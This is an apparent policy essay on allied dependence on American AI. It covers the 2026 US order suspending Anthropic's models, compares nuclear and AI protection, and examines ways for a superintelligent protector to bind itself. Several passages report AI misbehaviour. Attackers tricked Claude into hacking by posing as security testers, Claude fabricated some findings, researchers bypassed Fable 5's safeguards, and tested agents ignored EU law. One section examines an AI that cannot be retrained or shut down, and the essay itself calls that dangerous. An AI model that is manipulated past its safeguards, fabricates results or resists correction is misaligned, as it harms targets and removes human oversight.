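Fear of losing American protection against Russia still affects what European governments agree to. In 2025 the EU gave up some of its freedom over tariffs when it accepted a trade deal with the United States, agreed at Turnberry in Scotland, that critics called lopsided and humiliating. Besch and Varma (2026) explain in *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that the EU accepted the deal partly to preserve the American security guarantee and to keep Washington involved in talks on Ukraine.

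About six months later, the Europeans refused President Trump's demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. In January 2026, the EU threatened to use its anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate against economic pressure. Markets fell, few Americans supported the demand, and Trump backed down. Besch and Varma accept that this was an easy test of European leverage. A demand with real support among Americans, such as one about China, would be a harder test.

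They conclude that the bargain Europe has had since 1945, in which it deferred politically to a benign protector, is "no longer tenable". They expect a more ordinary relationship between unequal partners, in which Europeans do less out of loyalty and make themselves harder to coerce. Washington cannot easily threaten to leave altogether, because it needs its European bases too. It has about 70,000 troops and more than 30 permanent bases there, and it relied on allied bases during its 2026 campaign against Iran.

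European governments have responded to their doubts mainly by rearming. Germany spent $58 billion on defence in 2022 and plans to spend about $205 billion in 2030. NATO's members promised in 2025 to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. The promise was a concession to Trump, but if Europeans keep it, they will have less reason to make such concessions later. They may not keep it, since *Let Europe rearm* (Cavanna 2026) notes that only 21 of NATO's 30 European members met the old target of 2 per cent in 2024, ten years after setting it. Cavanna writes for Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to do less in Europe, and sees the promise as an opportunity for the United States to do less there.

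Besch and Varma think Europe could end a substantial share of its military dependence by 2030. Replacing some advanced American capabilities would take a decade or more, and Europe is not yet trying to replace the nuclear umbrella, despite its talks with France. Similar doubts have led South Koreans to think again about building a bomb. In a survey reported in The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), nearly 77 per cent thought their country needed its own nuclear weapons.

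Rearmament may not restore much of Europe's freedom of action if American power over Europe comes to depend on something other than military protection. Besch and Varma suggest that reliance on American technology may overtake reliance on American troops as Washington's greatest source of leverage. A Germany with a large army but no good AI of its own might then depend on the United States about as much as before.

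### How the two umbrellas differ

The table compares the nuclear umbrella with an AI umbrella of the kind that a state with superintelligence might offer.

| | Nuclear umbrella | AI umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Does the protector need allied territory? | Yes for early bombers, less for long-range missiles; still yes for conventional forces | Useful for data centres, but it could build them at home |
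| Does protection put the protector's own cities at risk? | Yes | Not much if it only repairs software; yes if it joins a war against a nuclear state |
| Does a rival offer an alternative? | The Soviet Union did, but few American allies would have accepted | China might, and so might the makers of weaker open-weight models |
| How fast can the protector withdraw? | Months or years to move troops, though allies can lose faith in a day | Hours, if the AI runs on its servers |
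| How much of daily life does protection reach? | Almost none | Hospitals, power grids, banks and offices |
| Can it cut off one ally alone? | Not easily, if the ally's neighbours stay protected | Yes |

The history of American air bases is mildly reassuring for allies. In the 1950s, American bombers needed airfields near the Soviet Union. Missiles and submarines made those airfields much less important in the 1960s, but the United States kept defending its allies, mainly because it did not want the Soviet Union to dominate western Europe. Similarly, an AI leader that no longer needed its allies' data centres or chips might still protect them as long as it had a rival to contain.

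Allies also had more alternatives during the Cold War than the table suggests. Hardly any wanted Soviet protection, but several could have built nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and a West German bomb would have alarmed both Washington and Moscow. This gave allies bargaining power. An ally's threat to build its own frontier model would be weaker if the leader's AI was improving so fast that the ally's model would be useless by the time it was ready.

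A slow withdrawal of protection gives an ally time to respond. A NATO member must give a year's notice before leaving. Carter's plan to remove ground troops from South Korea would have taken several years, which gave opponents in Congress and the armed forces time to change his mind. A protector could suspend an AI service before the ally's parliament had met. It could also restore the service just as quickly, so it might be tempted to use suspension as an ordinary bargaining tactic.

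Nuclear protection is also hard to withhold in small amounts. The United States and West Germany quarreled over chicken tariffs in the 1960s, but no American president could credibly have threatened to let the Soviet Union conquer West Germany over them. An AI protector could delay an update by a week, slow down a service or supply last year's model, and such small penalties would be credible in small disputes. An ally could therefore keep its freedom on questions of war and peace but lose much of it in matters such as privacy law, taxes and medical regulation, where the nuclear umbrella gave Washington little influence.

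Cutting off one ally would be simple too. De Gaulle could send American troops home because France would benefit from the defence of West Germany in any case. If American AI protected German hospitals from hackers but not French ones, French hospitals would be a little safer because infections would spread less, but nobody would be repairing their software. An ally that left an AI umbrella could not rely on the protection given to its neighbours, as France did.

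### Whether cheaper protection would be more reliable

An AI umbrella might seem easier to believe in than a nuclear one. If American AI could stop an attack on Japan's power grid without endangering any Americans, a president would have little reason to break a promise to do so. Japan could also watch the AI stop attacks every day, whereas nobody can test a nuclear guarantee until a disaster is close.

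But a protector that faces less risk may still demand as much from its ally, or more. In the earlier notation, the smallest concession that makes protection worthwhile for the protector is C/b. That was 10 when the cost was 10 and the benefit from each unit of autonomy was 1. Suppose AI cut the cost to 2, but also made allied bases, chips and support nearly worthless to the protector, so that b fell to 0.1. The smallest worthwhile concession would then double to 20. An ally willing to give up only 15 would get no protection, unless the protector acted from kindness or habit.

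If b fell only to 0.5, the smallest concession would be 4, and the ally could do better than it did under the nuclear umbrella. Allies should therefore welcome AI that makes them cheaper to defend, as long as the protector still needs them. This will probably be the case for the next few years, while the United States depends on Dutch machines and Korean memory chips and wants help against China. The danger is that b will keep falling when C is already low.

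The protector could demand more than C/b, which is only the least it would accept. The most it could get is V, which would rise if AI-enabled attacks became more frightening. During the Cold War the Soviet threat raised V, but it also made western Europe more valuable to the United States. Attacks by criminals or terrorists using AI would make an ally more desperate for help without making it more useful to its protector.

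Low risk to the protector would also make its threats to leave more believable. When an American government threatened to abandon West Germany, the Germans could reply that the Soviet Union might then take over the richest part of Europe, which would have hurt the United States too. A superintelligent state that switched off an ally's cyberdefence might lose only some revenue. The ally could therefore trust its protector more in a crisis with a third country, but it would have less reason to think it could win a quarrel with the protector itself.

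The risk to the protector may not be so low in practice. If American AI directed Japan's drones in a war with China, the Chinese government might treat the United States as a party to the war. As long as China's nuclear weapons could survive an attack, the president would again have to risk American cities to protect Japan. An AI umbrella would then be less reliable against invasion than against hackers.

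A large attack could also leave too few defenses to go around, a problem the nuclear umbrella never had. The same American arsenal can deter attacks on more than 30 countries at once because a threat uses up no weapons unless it is carried out. Repairing software and intercepting drones, however, use up computing power and interceptors every time. If a new kind of attack hit every country in the same week, Washington might intend to help Japan and still use most of its chips to protect American hospitals first.

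## What allies' reliance on American AI shows so far

The United States has already cut its allies off from frontier models once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. The episode shows how suddenly allies can lose access to American AI. But because no ally had done anything to provoke the order, it is weak evidence of whether Washington would cut off access to make an ally obey.

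### The cut-off and its reversal

Ten days earlier, allies' access had been improving. Anthropic announced on 2 June that its Project Glasswing programme would let about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos Preview to secure their software (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The programme's first 50 or so members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new countries included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and much of western Europe, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. NATO was also reportedly among the new members (9to5Mac, 2026).

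On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse by hackers. The Commerce Department's order arrived three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details.

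Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do them too. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and outsiders had little to compare it with. The government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared.

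The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the order's legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence. It relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

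The letter stretched these powers a long way. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code, and since 2009 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export. The letter also applied a rule about hostile intelligence services to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. But allies can't rely on the courts to restore access quickly, and a bill before Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access.

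The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less formal. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, said that the company was limiting the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. The company objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration approved a wide release after more tests. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no permission and that President Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. The request kept allies waiting just as an order would have, but left nothing to challenge in court.

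The table shows who could use each model.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet available |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet available |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Some American organisations | A small group of partners known to the government |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Some American organisations, with talks about others | The public, from 9 July |

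Accounts differ on whose access Washington ended. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes Washington as ending global access, while Winter-Levy and his Carnegie co-authors describe an order to end foreign access. The order covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not require a general shutdown. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not check nationality.

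Some American users regained access first. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, while Anthropic was still discussing with officials when its foreign partners could regain access. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, became available to everyone again the next day.

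The cut-off won Washington concessions from Anthropic, but none from an ally. Anthropic promised American agencies early access to its most advanced models for testing, rapid warnings when safeguards failed, and computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement inconveniences allied users, whose governments did not negotiate it.

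Some observers suspected that the administration's real aim was to punish Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in February. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were also worried about the technology. Either way, allies lost access because of a dispute that didn't involve them.

### Losing the defence but not the threat

Losing access to a model that finds software flaws is more dangerous than losing an ordinary program, because attackers may still have a similar model. A model that can read code, search for weaknesses and try thousands of possibilities can help someone break into a hospital's network or repair it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this is why access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence.

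In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group had tricked Claude into believing it was doing security testing. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it invented some of its findings, so people had to check them, and the group broke into only a few of its targets. Attacks like this are also cheap. In a British government test in early 2026, the best public model completed just over half of a simulated attack, and each full attempt cost about £65.

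Defenders have had successes too. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google warned programmers in time for them to fix the flaw before anyone exploited it.

A defender cut off from the best AI model would find fewer software flaws before attackers do. Suppose a power company's software contains 60 hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders are searching for them independently. If both sides search equally fast, the defenders will find about 30 first. If the cut-off makes the defenders five times slower, they will find only about 10 first, and the attackers will find the other 50. An export order would not slow attackers who use stolen access or an open-weight model.

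In practice, the damage from a short interruption is probably much smaller. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures, such as default passwords and unpatched systems, which a country can correct without frontier AI. Anthropic says the main bottleneck is now checking and repairing the flaws its models have already found. If an American company uses Mythos to fix an operating system, German hospitals that run it can also install the update. An ally would be most exposed in software that few others use, such as a national medical records system.

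### What allies said and what they changed

European leaders had a chance to respond at the G7 summit in Evian, France, which began three days after the order. Macron called the American action "strictly nationalist" and pleaded forcefully for access, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies might lose value if they could switch off their customers like a light, and promised more money for French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. The National (2026) quotes her as saying that shared access was in the "mutual interest" of both sides. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the order began an era of weaponising American AI against traditional allies.

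Politicians and the press elsewhere reacted in much the same way. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), a South Korean report, asked in its headline whether the United States saw its allies as enemies. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that others could unplug a dependent nation overnight. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had suddenly lost Fable 5. But the model had been on sale for only three days, so no hospital can have relied on it much. People were mostly reacting to what the order implied about the future.

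According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models for cyber defence. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) does not mention the scheme or access to frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and cyber experts to keep discussing frontier AI. They also urged all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, but in a passage about energy.

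When NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Fable 5 was back and GPT-5.6 was about to be released, but many European governments still wanted Mythos. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described allies as frustrated by Washington's rapid policy changes but expected the summit to say little about them officially. In the summit declaration, as quoted in *NATO Summit of Heads of State and Government Declaration issued* by Turkey's Directorate of Communications, allies say they are building a shared military cloud and "adopting powerful AI models". That sentence does not specify whose models these are or who could withdraw them.

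The Estonian think tank ICDS judges in *NATO After Ankara* (2026) that European governments mainly wanted to avoid a public argument with the United States, and succeeded. This fits the worry that dependent allies keep quiet. But they also needed American help with Ukraine and American troops in Europe, so it would be wrong to attribute much of their restraint to AI.

By the autumn, allies had changed less than their speeches in June suggested they would. The Commission published the EU's technological sovereignty package, which aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, nine days before the cut-off order, though the package is sometimes treated as a response to it. Nolan reports that the package would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts. At the end of October, Winter-Levy and his co-authors wrote that many governments had "yet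 to make serious moves of any kind".

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that satellite navigation shows what may come next. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny access in a crisis. European governments built their own system, Galileo, even though they were American allies. It first offered services in 2016, about 17 years after the European Commission proposed it. Navigation satellites can still be useful after taking that long to build, but an AI model can fall badly behind within a year.

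### Military reliance

Ukraine is not a treaty ally, but it has much more experience than NATO's members of depending on American technology in a war. Its case shows what a protector can do to a country that urgently needs its help. On 28 February 2025, President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House. Within a week, the United States had paused arms deliveries and intelligence sharing. It had also suspended Ukraine's access, through a US government programme, to commercial satellite images from the American company Maxar.

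American officials said they would reconsider the pause if Ukraine moved towards peace talks. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume its help immediately. Ukraine might have accepted anyway, since it expected Russia to refuse. But the United States clearly used a cut-off to influence a partner's decision about its own war, and the episode took less than two weeks.

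Ukraine also has reason to worry about its reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which its soldiers use to communicate and to control drones. Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, a decision he seems to have made himself. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not agree to a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement that April, but on better terms than Washington had first proposed, so even a country at war kept some ability to bargain.

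Ukraine has also found partial substitutes. Macron said in January 2026 that France was supplying two-thirds of the intelligence Ukraine received, though outsiders can't check the figure. European companies sell radar satellite images too. Nobody in Europe yet offers a full replacement for Starlink, which relies on thousands of satellites.

American limits on satellite images can affect allies even when Washington has no dispute with them. Planet Labs' decision to withhold images of Iran left its customers with less independent evidence about a war the United States was fighting. A European government deciding whether to lend its bases for that war might have to rely on Washington's account of what was happening.

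Britain's armed forces are becoming more reliant on American software, though they are not under this kind of pressure. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with the American company Palantir to develop AI for military planning and targeting. The same month it agreed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a system that can run without an internet connection. After the June cut-off, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence, because the best models now matter in drones, defences against drones, and cyber security.

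A disconnected system gives Britain considerable protection against a sudden cut-off, because its American supplier cannot turn it off remotely. It would still need updates, spare parts and people who understood the software. If Washington stopped the updates, British commanders could probably carry on as normal for some weeks, but they would struggle against an enemy that changed its drones every month. They could find out how long they would last by running exercises without the supplier's help. Britain is in a similar position with its Trident missiles, which it can fire without American permission but cannot maintain alone indefinitely.

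### Whether Washington has used the power

Washington can clearly cut allies off from AI, but there is much less evidence that it has done so to extract concessions. As Mayer Brown describes the two Commerce Department letters, both were about licences for a company and neither contained any demand on a foreign government, so an ally could not have ended the cut-off by making concessions.

The United States has made demands of allies in related disputes. According to Leicht, American negotiators brought up food standards in talks with Britain on a technology deal. Nolan cites the economist Cristina Caffarra, who argues that the European Commission weakened the preference for European suppliers in its sovereignty package under pressure from Washington. According to a report carried by the Grenada Chronicle, Trump warned that American arms for Ukraine would stop if European governments did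 not help reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. These cases show that the American government is willing to link unrelated issues, which makes a threat to switch off an AI model easier to imagine, though none of them involved one. Governments also have good reasons to keep such demands private.

The quick reversal in June may be less encouraging for allies than it looks. Anthropic said that the order had forced it to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and many of them were American. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the reversal by saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He may also have cared about the allies' complaints, but the first exemptions went to American organisations. If Anthropic had been able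 to check its customers' nationality, Americans would have had little reason to complain, and the restrictions might have lasted longer.

Commercial pressure still gives Washington a reason to be careful. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. This would be costly for companies that have borrowed and raised enormous sums expecting to sell to customers around the world.

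Allies also had alternatives in June. An engineer in Munich who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, released only weeks before, or switch to GPT-5.5. Chinese open-weight models were another option, and no American order could remove copies that people had already downloaded. But the Chinese models were much weaker at the hardest hacking tasks. China could also stop releasing new ones, as Woodward and Rogoyski warn, perhaps after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

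### How much would carry over to superintelligence

A protector could probably withdraw a superintelligence on its own servers as quickly as a chatbot. The legal doubts about the June order might not matter much once superintelligence existed, because a government that regarded AI as its most important weapon would probably pass whatever laws it needed. Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect restrictions to become more aggressive if progress speeds up and models gain stronger military abilities.

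The reasons for withholding a model would also be stronger. In June, Anthropic could argue that the danger was minor and that other models could do the same things. Nobody could say this about an AI far ahead of all others. American officials might sincerely believe that sharing it with Belgium would endanger everyone, and Belgian officials might find it hard to disagree.

The main reasons for the quick reversal would be weaker with superintelligence. The state that had it might need foreign customers less, and would be able to tell who was American. Allies would have no similar model to use instead. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, partly because anyone could copy the software. Copying a superintelligence would be much harder if its owner guarded the weights and only a few countries had enough chips to run it.

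An 18-day interruption would also do more harm if AI were improving faster. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so a country 18 days behind has AI that can handle tasks about 11 per cent shorter than the leader's. If progress were ten times as fast, the leader's AI could handle tasks about three times as long as the other country's. Allies could wait out the cut-off of June 2026 with an older model, but at that speed, it might be useless against a new attack when diplomats had only begun to negotiate.

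## Whether the protector could bind itself

An American president could promise today that the United States will never use superintelligence to coerce Japan. Even if Japan's ministers believed the president meant it, they would still wonder whether a later president, with far more power and no need for Japanese bases or chemicals, would have any reason to keep the promise. If the protector could bind itself, allies could accept its help with much less fear. The protector would also benefit, because allies would have less reason to obstruct its rise.

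### Why a rising state's promises are weak

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when a settlement would spare them both the losses of war. One of his answers is that nobody can hold a rising state to a settlement once it has become stronger. The rising state will have more bargaining power later and a reason to use it, so the problem can arise even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other.

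Suppose, with invented numbers, that allied chips and machines are worth 100 to the United States while it is racing China. In return, it gives its allies AI worth 20 to them and promises not to exploit them in the next period, when doing so would gain it 40 and lose them 40. If it broke the promise, it would lose 10 in reputation, plus whatever the allied supplies were still worth to it by then. If they were worth 60, it would lose 70 to gain 40, so it would keep the promise. If superintelligence had cut their value to 5, it would lose only 15, so it would break the promise. Keeping the promise stops being in America's interest once the supplies are worth less than 30.

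Allies who foresee this expect to gain 20 now and lose 40 later, so they may refuse to help. The United States would then lose supplies worth 100 because it could not give up an option worth 25 to it. It would be better off if someone could prevent it from using that option.

But refusing is safe only if the United States needs allied help to win. If it had an even chance of reaching superintelligence alone, and would then squeeze everyone, the allies would also lose 20 on average by refusing. *A Flawed Framework* (Glaser 2019) similarly explains that weak states join alliances that hardly protect them from the strongest member, because their other options may be worse.

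Fearon's own model is about war between rivals. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its chance later. Let δ be the value of next year's gains relative to this year's, and c the cost of war to the declining state, in units where a year's control of everything in dispute is worth 1. The declining state does better by attacking at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.9 and δ is 0.9, the declining state should attack unless its losses from war would exceed 31. Permanent control of everything in dispute is worth only 10 in these units, so only a catastrophic war would deter it. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not expect an invasion. An ally of a superintelligent state would have to fear the same kind of peace.

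A small concession can create the same problem if it shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they could not trust that he wouldn't use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. An ally that lets its protector's software into its power grid might likewise worry that the protector will use that access to demand more.

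Fearon also mentions that the rising state can remedy this by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, so that they had less reason to attack. Similarly, the United States would reassure Japan more by changing what a later president could do, or the consequences of doing it, than by making a more solemn promise.

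### Ikenberry's case for restraint

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that leading states have restrained themselves before. In *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000), he writes that the winner of a great war can dominate other states, withdraw, or build institutions that persuade them to accept its lead. These institutions limit what the winner can do with its advantage, much as a constitution limits a party that has just won an election, and that makes its lead acceptable to the others.

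Ikenberry's main case is the United States after 1945. No state had ever emerged so dominant from so large a war, yet between 1944 and 1951 the United States helped create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and its alliance with Japan. It gave up some freedom of action and in return locked other countries into an order that suited it. He thinks democracy made the bargain believable, because allies could see how Washington made decisions and could lobby the people who made them. Earlier attempts were less successful. Most of the powers that made peace in 1815 were not democracies and could not bind themselves convincingly, and in 1919 Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness helped ruin an achievable bargain.

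The obvious objection is that the United States still needed its allies. Walt (2026) writes in *The Predatory Hegemon* that Washington treated close allies benevolently during the Cold War because American leaders thought containing the Soviet Union depended on those allies' well-being. Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes it hard to tell how much the institutions contributed, so he relies on what happened after 1991, when the Soviet threat was gone but NATO and the other institutions survived.

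That is a reasonable test, but later events count against him. Walt describes the second Trump administration as extracting concessions from allies by casting doubt on its promises to defend them. NATO and the treaty with Japan were still in force at the time. Ikenberry himself told Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, that the order's collapse had become more likely, but that the United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress. It seems that the institutions made it hard for a president to abandon allies outright, but that pressing them for concessions is much easier.

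Glaser argues that this weakness is general. Breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation, but if the stakes are high enough, the state gains more than it loses by breaking it, and weak states most need protection when the stakes are high. After 1945 Britain and France did not trust a purely European institution to restrain a recovering West Germany, so they wanted American power in Europe as well. No outside power could similarly restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

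Superintelligence would also remove much of the leader's motive to bind itself. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters with Jervis and Schweller about Ikenberry's book, Nau quotes the book's explanation that a leader accepts limits because it is "sitting on a declining power base" and wants rules that will preserve its advantages after others catch up. A state whose AI lead was growing would expect its power to rise. But if it expected rivals to catch up within a year or two, Ikenberry's logic would apply again.

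Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. American democracy might not survive this, and allies could then no longer count on Congress, the courts or voters to restrain a president.

Robert Jervis agrees that institutions rarely stop a great power at the moment of decision, but he thinks they affect which options it has by then. Britain, Germany and the United States did not use chemical weapons against one another in the Second World War partly because their armies disliked such weapons and had neglected them between the wars. An alliance that kept American agencies from wanting certain kinds of AI might restrain a later president in the same way.

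### A switch in allied hands

Forethought suggests that allies could demand the means to disable American data centres. If the United States cut off their access to its best AI, they would destroy the data centres. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that the United States would agree to it in advance. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and mentions a variant in which the data centres are somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

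In the earlier example, a superintelligent United States could gain 40 by breaking its promise and would lose only 15. Suppose that it would lose another 200 if its data centres were destroyed. If it thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the allies would carry out their threat, its expected loss would rise to 75 and it would keep its promise. At 10 per cent, the expected loss would be 35, slightly less than the gain of 40, so it would still break the promise.

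Allies might well hesitate to destroy the chips, because their own hospitals could depend on the same data centres and Washington might treat the destruction as an act of war. A switch that stopped the chips without damaging them would be easier to use, so the threat to use it would be more believable.

The United States would have to let foreigners install the switches, probably over the objections of its armed forces. Allies would have to check that the switches worked at every important site and that no copy of the AI was running anywhere else. The United States could get around the switches by building a secret data centre or by having its AI find a flaw in them. It could also reduce allies' access so gradually that no single step seemed to justify a response. And the switches would no longer give allies leverage once AI had designed weapons and factories that could run without those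 data centres.

The new danger is that someone might use the switch by mistake, or that China might steal the means to use it. Suppose five allies each held a switch that could stop everything, and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of an accident or a theft. The chance of at least one would be about 5 per cent a year. If three of the five had to act together, and the risks were independent, the chance would fall to about one in 100,000 a year. But Washington could then block the switch by winning over three allies instead of all five.

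### AI that refuses to attack allies

In the second stage of Forethought's plan, superintelligence would refuse to violate allies' sovereignty in any way, not just by attacking them. The United States would still grow much richer than its allies, but their citizens could be rich too, and free of American interference.

In Forethought's optimistic case, the United States could bind itself and still become as rich as it liked and keep itself safe. It would lose only the ability to seize control of other countries, which it does not much want anyway. In return, other countries would trade with it and would not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

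Lawyers have worked on a more modest version. O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in government should refuse illegal orders, as a good official would. But American law does little to protect foreigners. To address this, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose in *Treaty-Following AI* that agents carry out their instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. If Japan and the United States signed such a treaty against interfering with each other's power grids, American agents would refuse to interfere with Japan's. Without a constraint like this, AI may weaken treaties. In an earlier blog post, *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe warns that AI which only does what its owner wants will have reasons to break the law, so promises made before AGI about conduct afterwards become harder to believe.

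Today's models are not close to reliable enough. Aithos, a Dutch non-profit, tested whether 12 popular models would follow EU rules on AI and data protection, as Euronews reported in *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026). A follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, put average compliance at 31 per cent. It rose only to 44 per cent when the testers supplied the text of the law and examples of the breaches to avoid, and the best model reached 70 per cent. Instructions are therefore a weak safeguard. Developers who trained a model specifically to respect one treaty might do much better, and an attack on an ally is easier to recognise than a breach of data protection law.

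Training an AI to refuse vaguer offences against allies would be harder. An AI that refused to bomb Japan might still agree to cut off Japan's cyberdefences or draft a ruinous tariff. Forethought therefore suggests also training superintelligence to ensure that allies keep equal access to frontier AI, which would address the cut-off but not the tariff.

American officials and AI companies would have to build the refusal into the AI, and allied inspectors would have to check both the training and the model in use. But even a perfect inspection would show only how the AI behaved that day, and the United States could retrain it the following week.

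Forethought's pessimistic case starts from this problem. For the refusal to be binding, the United States would have to be unable to remove it however hard it tried. It could not retrain the AI, turn it off or replace it with a more powerful one. Congress could not override the refusal by law, and the armed forces could not destroy the AI's data centres. An AI that could withstand all of this would hold political and military power permanently. Inspectors would have to predict, in Forethought's comparison, "who would win this civil war", rather than check a technical property of a model.

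Most Americans would probably regard such a handover as insane, and allies should be frightened of it too. If the designers had made a mistake about what the AI valued, nobody could correct it. Developers' ability to retrain or shut down a model is one of the main protections against losing control of AI, and this design would deliberately remove it. Forethought thinks the realistic path is to hand over control gradually, with no clear point at which people could no longer take it back.

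A refusal that the United States could remove only slowly and publicly would be much safer. Suppose that retraining the government's AI took three months and needed the approval of Congress and the work of several hundred engineers. Some of them might object or warn the allies, as soldiers might if a president ordered an attack on Japan. Allies would have three months to respond, but that would help only if they still had leverage. This design would therefore only supplement allied leverage, whereas Forethought wants the second stage to work even after that leverage is gone.

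### Published rules for government AI

Forethought also recommends that allies start by demanding to see the specifications of powerful AI used in the American government. A specification describes how a model should behave, including which orders it should refuse. Washington could publish one with little effort and without giving up control of anything.

It would also prove little. Allies would need a way to check that the model in use matched the document, and American agencies could keep a second, secret model for orders that the published one would refuse. A president could also change the document, though allies would at least notice if it or a clause about them disappeared. Full publication could also help an enemy in war, who could put its launchers beside a hospital if it knew that American drones would never fire near one.

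Even so, publication might have some of the slow effects that Jervis describes. Engineers and officers who had worked for years under a public rule against interfering with allies could cite the rule when a superior asked them to break it. Allies would be foolish to rely on publication alone, but it is the only one of these devices they could plausibly obtain soon.

### Sharing the leading project

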